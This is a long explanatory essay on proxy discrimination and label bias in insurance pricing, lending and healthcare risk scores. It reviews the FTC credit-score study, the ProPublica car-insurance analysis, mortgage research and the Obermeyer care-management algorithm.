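Each of the 400 features has a correlation of only about 0.05 with the trait. A compliance team that rejects features with correlations above 0.3 would approve all of them, even though their sum has a correlation of 0.71 with the trait. If the team instead rejected every feature with a statistically significant correlation in a sample of 10,000 customers, it would reject nearly all 400 and have almost nothing left to price with. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* proposes an "Input Accountability Test" for reviewing a model's inputs. Applying such a test to one input at a time would raise the same difficulty.

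Common measures can miss even a strong signal in a single feature. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) shows this with 10,000 synthetic records in which 20% of people belong to the protected group. For one feature, the share of group members jumped only within a narrow range of values. At the strongest setting, group members made up 91% of the people in that range, but the feature's correlation with the group was 0.02 and its AUC was 52%. A flexible model could still isolate that range with two splits. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, proposes dividing each feature into bands and checking the band with the highest share of group members. This test catches such ranges but examines one feature at a time, and Sharma's own simulations include two features that jointly relate to the group but individually pass it.

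Deleting the worst feature may achieve little for the same reason. Suppose the insurer adds a postcode score to the 400 independent features, and the score differs between the groups by a full standard deviation. On its own, the score has an AUC of 76%, which would put it at the top of any list of suspected proxies. Yet deleting it lowers the AUC of the full set of features only from 94% to 92%. The regression's estimate of the trait then puts one eighth more weight on each remaining feature, and the price gap from inferring the trait falls only from about $56 to $50.

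Deleting a feature can also make a model less accurate, because the feature may predict losses for legitimate reasons. Using California census data, Sharma found that low education was a proxy for one racial category in a model that predicted income. Removing education lowered the model's AUC from 89.6% to 88.7%. Sharma then used the other features to adjust each person's education value, so that no range of values indicated a person's group as strongly. At three settings of one version of this method, the adjusted feature kept between 51% and 89% of the accuracy that deletion would have lost. The method requires group data for training, and it does not remove the group information in the other features.

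### Evidence from mortgages and car insurance

Two older mortgage studies tested these mechanisms on data with far fewer features than some current models use. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) simulated a lender using more than 40 variables from Boston mortgage applications. Gillis generated the defaults from a model of which applications lenders had rejected, scaled to match published default rates. The simulated lender trained its model on 2,000 borrowers and applied it to another 2,000.

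The other variables predicted whether a borrower was older than the area's median age with an AUC of 84%, and marital status with an AUC of 90%. Gillis then removed race and the ten variables that correlated most with it. The gap in median predicted risk between white and minority borrowers narrowed but did not close. It narrowed partly because the model had fewer variables to distinguish between borrowers in general.

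The AUCs are strong evidence that deleted traits remain recoverable, even from fairly traditional data. The remaining racial gap is weaker evidence of proxy discrimination, because accurate measures of risk could also produce a gap. The simulated defaults came from lenders' decisions, so any bias in those decisions may have entered the target. Gillis argues that ordinary loan variables predict race better than postcodes do, but the article gives an AUC of 79% for the loan variables and 86% for postcode areas. These figures contradict the claim unless they were swapped.

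Deleting race can also widen the gap in predicted risk between groups. In another of Gillis's simulations, ability is equally common in all groups and reduces defaults, but the lender sees only whether a borrower went to college. Because colleges discriminate against minority applicants, attendance is a weaker signal of their ability. A model without race gives attendance the same weight for everyone and overestimates the risk of minority borrowers. Including race allows a different weight for each group, which brings the predictions closer together.

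In *Predictably Unequal?* (2020), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues asked how much of machine learning's advantage comes from inferring race. They used data on 9.4 million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013 to predict which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind within three years. They compared a random forest with a logit, the traditional regression for yes-or-no outcomes. The logit grouped income, credit score and loan-to-value ratio into bands. They trained both models on 70% of the loans and tested them on the rest.

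A more flexible model can affect racial groups differently even if it infers nothing about race. If default risk rises steeply at both very low and very high values of some feature, a lender using a curved model charges borrowers at the extremes more than one using a straight line would, so a group with more people at the extremes pays more. Fuster and colleagues call this effect flexibility. They distinguish it from triangulation, in which race predicts default beyond what the permitted features explain and the model infers race from combinations of those features.

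To separate the effect of the random forest's flexibility from that of inferring race, the researchers added the borrowers' race to the logit. If the random forest had done better mainly by inferring race, this should have removed most of its advantage. Adding race produced only 2% to 8% of the total improvement between the logit without race and the random forest with it, depending on the measure of accuracy. When they switched to the random forest first and then added race, race accounted for 9% to 23%. In either order, most of the improvement came from flexibility.

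This finding applies only to what the random forest added to the logit. The logit's features could already predict whether a borrower was Black or Hispanic with an AUC of 74.8%, and the random forest raised this only to 75.3%. The decomposition does not show how much the logit relied on inferred race. The features were standard underwriting variables, so the result may not extend to purchase histories or social media data.

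In a simulated competitive market, the random forest raised the share of Black borrowers whom lenders would accept from 77.7% to 79.3%. It also increased the amount by which their average interest rate exceeded the market average, from 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers conclude that machine learning helps disadvantaged groups obtain mortgages but has unequal effects on the rates they pay.

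More recently, Côté and colleagues estimated how leaving out a trait affects insurance prices, using data on about 768,000 vehicles insured in Québec. They treated a low credit score, which about 40% of the sample had, as the protected trait. Simply omitting it would give most customers a modest discount, but could overcharge a vulnerable minority by 15% to 30%. The model had only 16 other features, so proxy discrimination can be substantial without hundreds of them.

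### Text and images

When a model uses text or images, the developer may have no separate column to delete. Insurers can convert a photograph or a claim note into an embedding, a list of numbers that a pricing model uses as features. Often nobody can say what an individual number means. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (Blier-Wong, 2026) gives the examples of a roof photograph that also shows expensive vehicles and a claim note whose wording reveals someone's language background.

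An embedding may reveal a trait only in combination with ordinary features such as location, so testing the embedding alone can miss the problem. Blier-Wong proposes predicting the trait from the ordinary features, from the embedding, and from both together. If the combination predicts the trait best, the embedding has added information about the trait, though this does not prove that the trait changes anyone's premium. A failed prediction does not prove that the trait is absent, because another method might find it.

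Embeddings can also increase proxy discrimination without adding any new data. Blier-Wong and Kusmenko used a language model to turn descriptions of policyholders' existing data into embeddings, then fitted a standard insurance regression to them. Predictions improved, especially with small samples. Blier-Wong warns that this re-encoding can make it easier for a model to exploit a protected trait that the original data already revealed. In the example of city owners and suburban renters, an embedding that placed the two groups close together would let even a simple regression produce higher premiums for them.

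Language models that read a person's own words raise a similar concern. Sharma cites research by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models assigned worse outcomes to speakers of African American English based on dialect alone. One possible remedy is to rewrite the text in standard English before the model reads it, but Sharma notes that researchers have not extensively evaluated whether this preserves the meaning.

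### When richer data reduce proxy discrimination

More features can also make a model rely less on a protected trait. For example, data on how a person drives can replace features that stand in for the driver's sex. But the same data may make the trait easier to infer.

The expression c × R² shows which effect is larger. Suppose a trait adds $100 to cost and the insurer's features explain 36% of the variation in the trait. Inferring the trait then adds $36 to the average price gap between the groups. Suppose the insurer then buys driving data that raise R² to 80% but also explain most of the cost difference, so that the trait adds only $20 among people who drive alike. The gap due to inference falls to $16. Shopping records that raised R² to 80% but explained none of the cost difference would instead have increased that gap from $36 to $80. With R² at 80%, the new data reduce the gap only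 if they bring the trait's remaining effect below $45.

Better data should therefore help most when the trait predicts losses only because it stands in for something measurable. But when a trait affects the outcome directly, as age or income from public assistance may affect the risk of default, Gillis expects more data mainly to help the model recover the trait, until a model without it makes almost the same predictions as a model with it. The same happens if the firm cannot record the true cause, or if the recorded target is skewed against a group, because better measures of actual risk would not explain the skew.

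A richer model may also be fairer than the human decisions it replaces. Huang and Hooker cite a study of small loans by Hu, Huang and colleagues, in which algorithms trained on biased human decisions partly reduced the bias without any fairness adjustment. Removing the bias from the training data further reduced the bias in the algorithms' decisions.

The insurer cannot tell from accuracy alone which effect has occurred, because the driving data and the shopping records would both improve its predictions. It would have to add the trait to each model and measure how much the trait still changes expected cost.

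## What studies of credit scores and insurance rates have found

### Credit-based scores in car insurance

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, made this comparison with real car insurance claims in *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007). Insurers had started using these scores in the mid-1990s to predict insurance claims, rather than loan defaults, from a person's late payments, debts and recent applications for credit. By 2007 all major US car insurers used them, and Congress had ordered the FTC to find out whether they acted as a proxy for race. The FTC combined credit data with policy and claims records from five insurers. Insurers do not record race, so the FTC took it from Social Security records, census data and a list of Hispanic surnames.

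The scores predicted claims. Insurers paid out 1.7 times as much on property damage claims for the lowest-scoring tenth of customers as for the highest-scoring tenth, after adjusting for age, driving history and other standard features. Scores also differed sharply by race, with 26% of Black drivers in the lowest tenth and only 3% in the highest. Neighbourhood income, age and sex explained little of this difference. Adjusting for them moved the median Black driver only from the 23rd percentile to the 27th.

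A score like this will raise Black drivers' average premium whether or not it is a proxy for race. To test whether it was a proxy, the economists first checked whether it predicted claims among drivers of the same race. It did in every racial group, so it was not purely a proxy.

The economists then left out the score and compared the claims of drivers of different races whose other features were the same. For collision cover, insurers paid out 43% more on Black drivers and 33% more on Hispanic drivers than on white drivers. For property damage liability, which pays for damage to other people's property, only Asian drivers cost significantly more than white drivers. Asian drivers' scores were close to the average, so the score could capture almost no racial difference in cost for this type of cover.

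Finally, the economists ran a coefficient-shift test, the comparison of weights used in the example of two districts. They fitted the model of claims without race, then with race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income, to see how far the score's weights shrank. The table shows, for each model, the cost of claims from policyholders in the lowest tenth of scores relative to those in the highest tenth.

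| Type of cover | Without race and income | With race and income |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily injury liability | 2.20 | 2.10 |
| Collision | 2.03 | 1.93 |
| Comprehensive (theft, vandalism, weather) | 1.95 | 1.74 |

For property damage liability the weights did not shrink, as the previous step would lead one to expect.

The economists expressed the shift as a change in predicted cost by combining the score's weights from the second model with every other weight from the first. The score raised the average predicted cost of Black drivers by 10% with its original weights and by 8.9% with the adjusted ones. The difference of 1.1 percentage points, about a ninth of the increase, is the FTC's estimate of the proxy effect. For Hispanic drivers, the increase fell from 4.2% to 3.5%, so the proxy effect was about a sixth of the increase. If a group of Black drivers would have a predicted cost of $1,000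 each without scores, using scores adds $100, of which $11 comes from the proxy effect.

The FTC concluded that scores had little effect as a proxy, but the effect was larger than average for some customers. For comprehensive cover, the cost of drivers of all races in the lowest tenth of scores relative to those in the highest tenth was 12% higher in the first model than in the second. The FTC warned that this might partly reflect local theft rates, which its data measured poorly.

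The economists also ran the test on other features and found proxy effects of similar proportions. The table shows how much each group's average predicted cost increases when the model includes the feature, before and after adjustment for race, ethnicity and income.

| Feature | Black drivers | Hispanic drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-based score | 10% → 8.9% | 4.2% → 3.5% |
| Geographic risk | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.3% → 2.2% |
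| Years with the insurer | 0.4% → 0.1% | 2.4% → 1.9% |
| Prior claims | 2.4% → 2.2% | 0.3% → 0.2% |

The FTC offered these figures for comparison, and they show that credit scores were not unusual. But an insurer uses all four features at once. Their proxy effects in the table sum to 2.3 percentage points for Black drivers and 2.4 for Hispanic drivers. The effects may not add up exactly in a real price, but the combined effect is probably larger than that of the credit score alone.

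Congress had also asked whether a different score could predict claims as well with smaller racial differences. The economists built their own score by selecting 15 of 180 credit variables. When they repeated the selection with controls for race, ethnicity and income, only two of the 15 changed. They also built a score using data from white customers alone, so that no variable could be selected because of its link to race. Eight variables changed, but the most important types of information, such as late payments and heavy debts, stayed the same. No version they tried narrowed the differences between groups without losing predictive power, though the FTC acknowledged that someone else might find one that did.

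### The dispute over the FTC's data

One of the five commissioners refused to endorse the report. Harbour (2007), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour*, objected that the FTC had relied on data that insurers volunteered, although it could have compelled them to answer. The records did not identify the companies, so nobody could check whether the selection had introduced bias. The data also lacked territory and prior claims, so the economists had to construct substitutes, and probably included too few high-risk drivers. Harbour concluded that the true proxy effect might be larger.

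Three other commissioners, Majoras, Kovacic and Rosch (2007), defended the study in *Statement of Chairman Deborah Platt Majoras*. They pointed out that the insurers did not know their customers' race and so could not have chosen records to produce a particular racial result. They added that a separate database of claims had confirmed the link between scores and losses. The Texas insurance department, which did compel insurers to provide data, had also found this link and lower average scores among Black and Hispanic customers.

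This defence is convincing on those two points. But the commissioners cited no independent check of the 1.1 percentage point estimate, which depends on how well the model measures race and the other causes of claims. Errors in the race data would tend to make the shift look smaller than it was. Controlling for income by neighbourhood could make it look larger, because some of the shift may come from income instead of race. The policies date from 2000 and 2001, so the estimate may not hold for current models with many more features.

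Both sides of the wider debate have cited the result as support. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) said that the FTC had found scores to be a proxy for race even with data "handpicked by the industry". The American Academy of Actuaries' *Discrimination* (2024) cites the same study as finding that the correlation between scores and claims was not simply a proxy for race, which would suggest that actuaries may use scores under their professional standard. The two readings are compatible because most of the score's effect on Black drivers' predicted cost remained after the adjustment, but a small part did not. Leibowitz (2007), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Jon Leibowitz*, accepted that scores were not principally a proxy but called the results "no cause for celebration" because scores differed by race.

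### Premiums and payouts by neighbourhood

The FTC's economists hardly used the premiums customers paid. In 2017 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and the magazine Consumer Reports compared insurers' quotes with payouts in each area. Their main article, ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas*, reports that some major insurers charged minority neighbourhoods as much as 30% more than other areas with similar accident costs.

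*How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* describes ProPublica's method. The journalists asked every state for data on payouts by postcode, but only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas provided it. They took each insurer's liability quotes for one imaginary customer, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. For each insurer, they fitted one curve relating the quote to the average payout in minority postcodes, and another for the remaining postcodes. They compared the two curves where payouts were high.

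In Illinois, 33 of 34 insurers charged over 10% more on average in minority ZIP codes. In riskier ZIP codes, 9 of 18 insurers in Texas and 8 of 21 in California did the same. In Missouri, ProPublica found disparities at 21 of 25 insurers that risk did not appear to justify.

James Lynch, chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, a trade body, replied for the industry in *Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (2017). He objected that the journalists had compared one driver's premium with the losses of all drivers in the area. In his example, people who drive 10,000 miles a year cost insurers $200 in claims, and those who drive 5,000 cost $100. Everyone in one postcode drives the longer distance, and everyone in a minority postcode drives the shorter one. An insurer that charges a 10,000-mile driver $200 in both places treats that driver identically,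 but the premium equals the average payout in the first postcode and is twice that in the second.

ProPublica and Consumer Reports replied in a letter printed in Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism* (2017). They said they had compared minority postcodes with other postcodes that had similar accident costs, unlike the two in Lynch's example. They also said they had repeated the analysis for more than 40 types of driver and got consistent results.

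Lynch's objection still holds against this answer if one changes the example. Suppose the average payout is $100 in both postcodes. In the minority postcode everyone drives 5,000 miles on dangerous roads, and in the other everyone drives 10,000 miles on roads half as dangerous. Someone who drives 10,000 miles would then cost the insurer $200 in the minority postcode and $100 in the other. An insurer that charged these amounts would seem to overcharge the minority postcode by 100%. Adding more types of driver doesn't solve the problem, because the comparison still uses the same average payouts.

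The mix of drivers could also hide a disparity. If residents of minority postcodes have lower credit scores, as the FTC's data suggest, those scores account for part of the average payout there. A teacher with excellent credit should then cost less to insure in a minority postcode than in a white postcode with the same average payout, so quoting her the same price in both would overcharge her in the minority postcode.

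Lynch also objected that the payouts depended on how much cover people bought. When customers choose low limits, insurers pay less for the same accident, so a quote for a high limit looks expensive compared with the area's payouts. The FTC had found that Hispanic and Asian customers bought lower liability limits on average. Of the four states, only California supplied payout data capped at a common level of cover, and a smaller share of its insurers showed gaps above 10%. But California requires insurers to give location less weight than driving record, which could also explain the smaller share.

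A third objection was that an insurer's own losses might differ from the state average. ProPublica could check this only for Nationwide, which had disclosed its losses by postcode in a California filing. When ProPublica used those figures, the gap at Nationwide's subsidiary Allied rose from 14% to 21%. This answers the objection for Allied but not for the other insurers, whose losses are not public.

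ProPublica also identified a possible cause in California that does not require a model to infer anyone's race. Insurers may group postcodes that have too few claims for a reliable estimate. A high-risk rural postcode then gets the average risk of its region, which can be lower than the state's own estimate for that postcode. Minority postcodes in cities have plenty of claims, so their residents get no such discount. The companies with the largest gaps said in their filings that they used this method.

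In 2026 Huang and Hooker reanalysed the Illinois quotes. The average quote was $482 in majority-minority postcodes, 35% higher than the $356 average elsewhere, while average payouts differed by only 12%. After controlling for payouts and for location in Chicago, they found that all 34 insurers charged more in majority-minority postcodes. The gap ranged from 9% to 43%, or from $34 to $158 a year.

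Huang and Hooker also ran a coefficient-shift test. When they added the racial makeup of the postcode to their model, the weight on payouts changed by more than 10% at 16 insurers, which they flagged for proxy discrimination. The FTC had run a similar test on claims, where a shift meant that the score had been predicting costs partly through race. Because Huang and Hooker modelled quotes instead, a shift in their test means that part of the apparent link between payouts and quotes came from racial makeup. It does not show which features the insurers used, or whether race would have helped to predict their claims. Huang and Hooker describe the analysis as an illustration of their method, not a definitive audit of any insurer.

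An audit that uses data on individual claims avoids these problems, but confidentiality can limit its conclusions. Côté and colleagues obtained such data from a Québec insurer and used their own models of its claims to estimate the overcharging caused by omitting credit scores. They could analyse only an altered version of the insurer's prices, so they drew no conclusion about whether its pricing was fair.

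### Mortgage rates at equal credit risk

A study of mortgage rates can often rule out the lender's default risk as the reason for a rate difference, because another institution bears that risk. Two government-sponsored enterprises (GSEs), Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, guarantee many US mortgages against default, and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures others. If two borrowers pose the same credit risk under the guarantor's rules, a difference in their interest rates does not compensate the lender for expected defaults.

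Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) found in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher rates than other borrowers with equivalent risk. The gap was larger in neighbourhoods with a high share of minority residents, and it cost minority borrowers over $450 million a year.

*Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an earlier version of the study, explains why the researchers examined fintech lenders, which process applications largely by software. If loan officers' prejudice caused the gap, replacing the officers with algorithms might narrow it. Bartlett and colleagues found similar gaps at fintech and other lenders for GSE mortgages. Fintech lenders had smaller gaps on FHA mortgages issued from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

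In the main rebuttal, Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo argued from FHA data that racial differences in interest rates may arise because some groups buy discount points more often. Borrowers can often pay this upfront fee for a lower rate, so two borrowers could receive the same offers and end up with different rates. This would weaken the conclusion that lenders charged minority borrowers more for the same loan.

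Even if the gap remains after accounting for points, it might not come from a proxy for race. A lender may charge more where it faces little competition, or to customers who seem unlikely to compare offers. Neighbourhood could help the lender identify such customers, either because of the area's racial makeup or because few lenders operate there. The difference in rates would look the same either way.

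### Personal loans and the search for a fairer model

Outside researchers rarely see all the features a lender uses, but Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, obtained them from a US fintech platform that approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. They studied 79,251 loans from 2019, using inferred race and sex. Their test compares how profitable loans to each group are, which should be about equal if the lender prices risk accurately and seeks the same return from everyone.

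Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3%, compared with 9.1% for women. Black borrowers and men therefore received favourable interest rates relative to how they repaid.

Coots and colleagues found evidence against two innocent explanations. The platform's target returns for Black borrowers and for men were among the highest, so it does not appear to have accepted lower returns from them because it considered them safer. The pattern also persisted in a simulation in which everyone accepted the first offer, which suggests that it did not arise only because those borrowers were better at shopping for cheap loans.

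The more likely cause was an error in the risk estimates. The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same features, without race or sex. Their model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated how often women would. The platform's interest rates suggested the same error, because among borrowers paying the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

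Adding race and sex to the substitute model corrected the errors for each group but barely changed its overall accuracy, raising the AUC from 66.5% to 66.7%. The change would have lowered the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised Black borrowers' average interest rate by 0.8 points. US lending law does not allow lenders to use such a model.

This result can occur together with proxy discrimination. In the earlier example of two districts, customers with the protected trait cost 240 on average and pay 208, so a profit test would show that the insurer undercharges them. Under the discrimination-free price they would pay only 190. The unaware price adds 18 to their average bill because the district is a proxy for the trait, but it stays below their full cost because the district is an imperfect proxy. The errors that Coots and colleagues found likewise suggest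 that the platform's features did not fully capture the differences in risk between groups, but they do not rule out a proxy effect.

The profit test also covers only the price of loans the platform made. A lender could refuse creditworthy Black applicants at random, offer fair rates to the rest, and still pass the test.

Upstart is a lender whose model uses education and employment as well as credit history. In 2020 it agreed with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, to let the law firm Relman Colfax act as an independent monitor. In reports published between 2021 and 2024, the firm found that the model approved Black applicants less often than white applicants. The firm then searched for less discriminatory alternatives, which are models that serve the lender's purpose about as well with smaller gaps between groups.

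Unlike the FTC's economists, the monitor found alternative models that narrowed the approval gap, with some loss of measured accuracy. Upstart and the monitor disagreed about how large a loss would disqualify an alternative. The monitor wanted to account for statistical uncertainty in the accuracy measures, since a small difference between two models may be due to chance. Upstart objected that even small losses could harm its business. The monitorship ended without resolving the dispute. An alternative with a smaller approval gap would matter for a disparate impact claim, but it would not prove that the original model used proxies.

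### Language models as loan officers

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen and co-authors, 2024) also tested how general-purpose language models judge loan applications. The researchers took real mortgage applications, varied the applicant's stated race and credit score, and asked models from three companies whether to approve each loan and what interest rate to charge. The models recommended more refusals and higher rates for Black applicants than for white applicants whose applications were otherwise identical. The differences were largest for applicants with low credit scores and for risky loans. Telling the model to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in rates.

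Only race differed within each comparison, which is strong evidence that race caused the difference. But the models could read the applicant's race, so the experiments show direct use of race rather than proxy discrimination. A lender that deleted race from its applications would remove the one thing the experiments varied, but names, addresses and writing style would remain. The experiments by Hofmann and colleagues with African American English are closer to a proxy test, because they varied dialect without stating anyone's race. The mortgage experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so they do not show how large the gap would be with current models.

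### Which findings show a proxy effect

Most of these studies lacked some of the data needed to compare models of losses with and without the trait, or measured something else.

| Study | Finding | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Scores raise Black drivers' predicted cost by 10%, or 8.9% after adjustment | A gap, and a small proxy effect for race and income combined |
| Côté and colleagues | Omitting credit score can overcharge some drivers by 15% to 30% | A proxy effect for credit score, not race |
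| Bartlett and colleagues | Minority borrowers pay higher rates at equal credit risk | A gap in rates, from an unknown cause |
| Upstart's monitor | The model approves fewer Black applicants | A gap in approvals |
| Coots and colleagues | Loans to Black borrowers earn less | A pricing error in Black borrowers' favour; any proxy effect remains unmeasured |
| ProPublica; Huang and Hooker | Minority postcodes get higher quotes at similar payouts | A gap in quotes that could come from proxies, the mix of drivers or pricing rules |
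| Bowen and co-authors | Language models treat identical applications differently by stated race | Direct use of race |

The Illinois quotes are the hardest to interpret, because the gaps are large and the public data are broken down only by postcode. An insurer there could apply the FTC's test to the postcode weights in a model of its own claims. If adding race to the model barely changed those weights, but quotes in minority postcodes still exceeded the predicted costs, the insurer would have to look for the cause in the steps between its cost model and its final prices.

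## Scoring patients by cost instead of need

The tests described so far compare models with and without a protected trait such as race, but they don't check whether the target is the right one. That is reasonable when an insurer predicts claims, because the insurer pays those claims. But often nobody records the outcome that a score's users care about, so developers train the model on something easier to measure. If this substitute understates the real outcome for one group, the target itself reflects the trait. The score can then rank that group too low, even if adding the trait to the model wouldn't improve its predictions. Computer scientists call this label bias, "label" being their word for the target.

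Paulus and Kent (2020), in a medical article also titled *Predictably unequal*, describe a model that chooses whom to screen for cancer. The model has to learn from diagnoses, and recorded rates of thyroid and breast cancer are inflated in affluent areas because people there get more tests. It would therefore direct more screening to people who already get plenty. Risk scores for doctors have a similar problem when they are trained to predict complaints or malpractice claims.

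### The care-management score

In the best-known case, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that US health systems use to choose patients for care management programmes. These give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, scores of this type cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

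The score used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. It predicted the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who considered whether they would benefit.

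The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015 and compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Counts of diagnoses can miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor, but blood pressure readings and laboratory results also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. They had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

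### Equal costs, unequal health

The score was nevertheless well calibrated for cost, meaning that patients with the same score had roughly the same average cost whatever their race. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. A fairness constraint measured against cost would therefore have required little correction.

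Both results are possible because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose, to take simpler numbers, that each condition costs $2,000 a year for white patients and $1,600 for Black patients. A predicted cost of $8,000 then describes a white patient with four conditions or a Black patient with five. If R is the predicted cost and k is a group's spending per condition, then

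average number of conditions at score R = R / k

A programme that accepts everyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000 requires Black patients to be sicker than White patients to qualify. This difference would be the same even if the model predicted every patient's cost perfectly.

The model could produce this result without inferring race. A patient who spent little last year will probably spend little next year, so past spending carries the difference in spending into the score. Since costs were roughly equal at each score, adding a patient's race would have barely improved the prediction of cost. A coefficient-shift test like the FTC's would probably have shown almost no proxy effect. The same test would have shown one if the target had been health, because Black patients were sicker than their scores implied.

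Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may have trouble getting transport or time away from work and children, and that mistrust or doctors' biases may also reduce care. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more preventive care than those assigned to white doctors. Black patients in the study also had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if they often got treatment late.

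### Trying other targets

The researchers estimated the effect on enrolment in two ways, with very different results. In one, a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which a real model would have to predict.

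The second estimate is a better guide to what changing the target can achieve. The researchers trained three models the same way on two thirds of the data, without race as an input, and tested them on the rest. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of active chronic conditions. The table shows how much of each outcome came from the 3% of patients with the highest scores, and what share of those patients were Black.

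| Target | Total cost | Avoidable cost | Chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while the other columns changed much less. Total cost is a doubtful target even for a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that these programmes mainly prevent sudden deterioration and increase some other kinds of spending, such as primary care. The model trained on avoidable cost found more of the spending that a programme might prevent than the model trained on total cost, and also selected more Black patients.

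Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. If doctors had instead chosen the patients predicted to have the most health conditions at each score, the share would have been 26.9%.

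### The developer's response and later checks

The developer, Optum, repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients. Obermeyer and colleagues report that Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the model's features and training process but changed the target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This was a first experiment, and the researchers hoped to build the improvement into a later version of the product.

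Optum confirmed the numbers but called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. It said the cost model was only one of many pieces of information used to choose patients, and that the doctor's expertise was the most important. The enrolment figures weaken this defence, at least at the hospital in the study. In an October 2019 letter quoted by Government Technology, New York's insurance and health regulators told Optum's parent, UnitedHealth Group, to show that the product was not racially discriminatory or to stop using it.

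Another vendor, Milliman (2020), tested two of its models for Medicare patients and found no sign that Black patients were sicker than white patients at the same score. The models relied on diagnoses instead of past spending. But a person who cannot get an appointment may also go without a diagnosis, so a test that measures sickness by diagnoses could miss some of the disparity.

A developer who has no better target than cost can sometimes improve a score by giving the model less information. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, trained two models to predict cost on synthetic patient records that Obermeyer's team had released. One used 150 features. The other used 128, leaving out past spending, age, sex and race. The smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it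 selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme.

Their explanation begins with two patients who have the same diagnoses, one of whom spent more last year. The higher spending suggests higher spending next year, but it may only mean that the patient has easier access to care. Let Y be need, Y′ the recorded cost, Z the doubtful feature and X the other features. If the model is linear in Z, leaving out Z reduces the average squared error in predicting need whenever

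E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] and E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)] have opposite signs

The same holds if the first term is zero and the model gives Z any weight. In that case, patients who are otherwise alike cost more when Z is higher but are no sicker. The first term involves need, which developers usually cannot observe, so they have to judge the term's sign from what they know about how the data arose.

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, used the same synthetic records to find where the original score went wrong. They converted it into a predicted number of chronic conditions and sorted patients with similar medical histories into five groups. The average prediction, 1.35 conditions, nearly matched the observed average of 1.36. But the score predicted 0.78 too few conditions for the sickest group, which contained a third of the records, and too many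 for the other four.

Black patients were at a disadvantage for two reasons. They were more likely to be in the sickest group, which included 49% of Black patients' records and 33% of white patients'. Within that group, the score also understated the number of conditions Black patients had by 0.61 more than it did for white patients. A model trained on health showed no detectable racial gap within any group, although a small gap of 0.13 conditions remained overall. The audit also found that a new model trained on cost overestimated the number of conditions women had by 0.73 relative to men. A hospital that checked only for racial gaps would not have noticed that its ranking put men too low.

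Such checks can be done with little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method for comparing possible prediction targets using only 1,024 patients. Among high-risk patients, the method detected a difference between Black and white patients when the target was cost, but not when it was chronic conditions.

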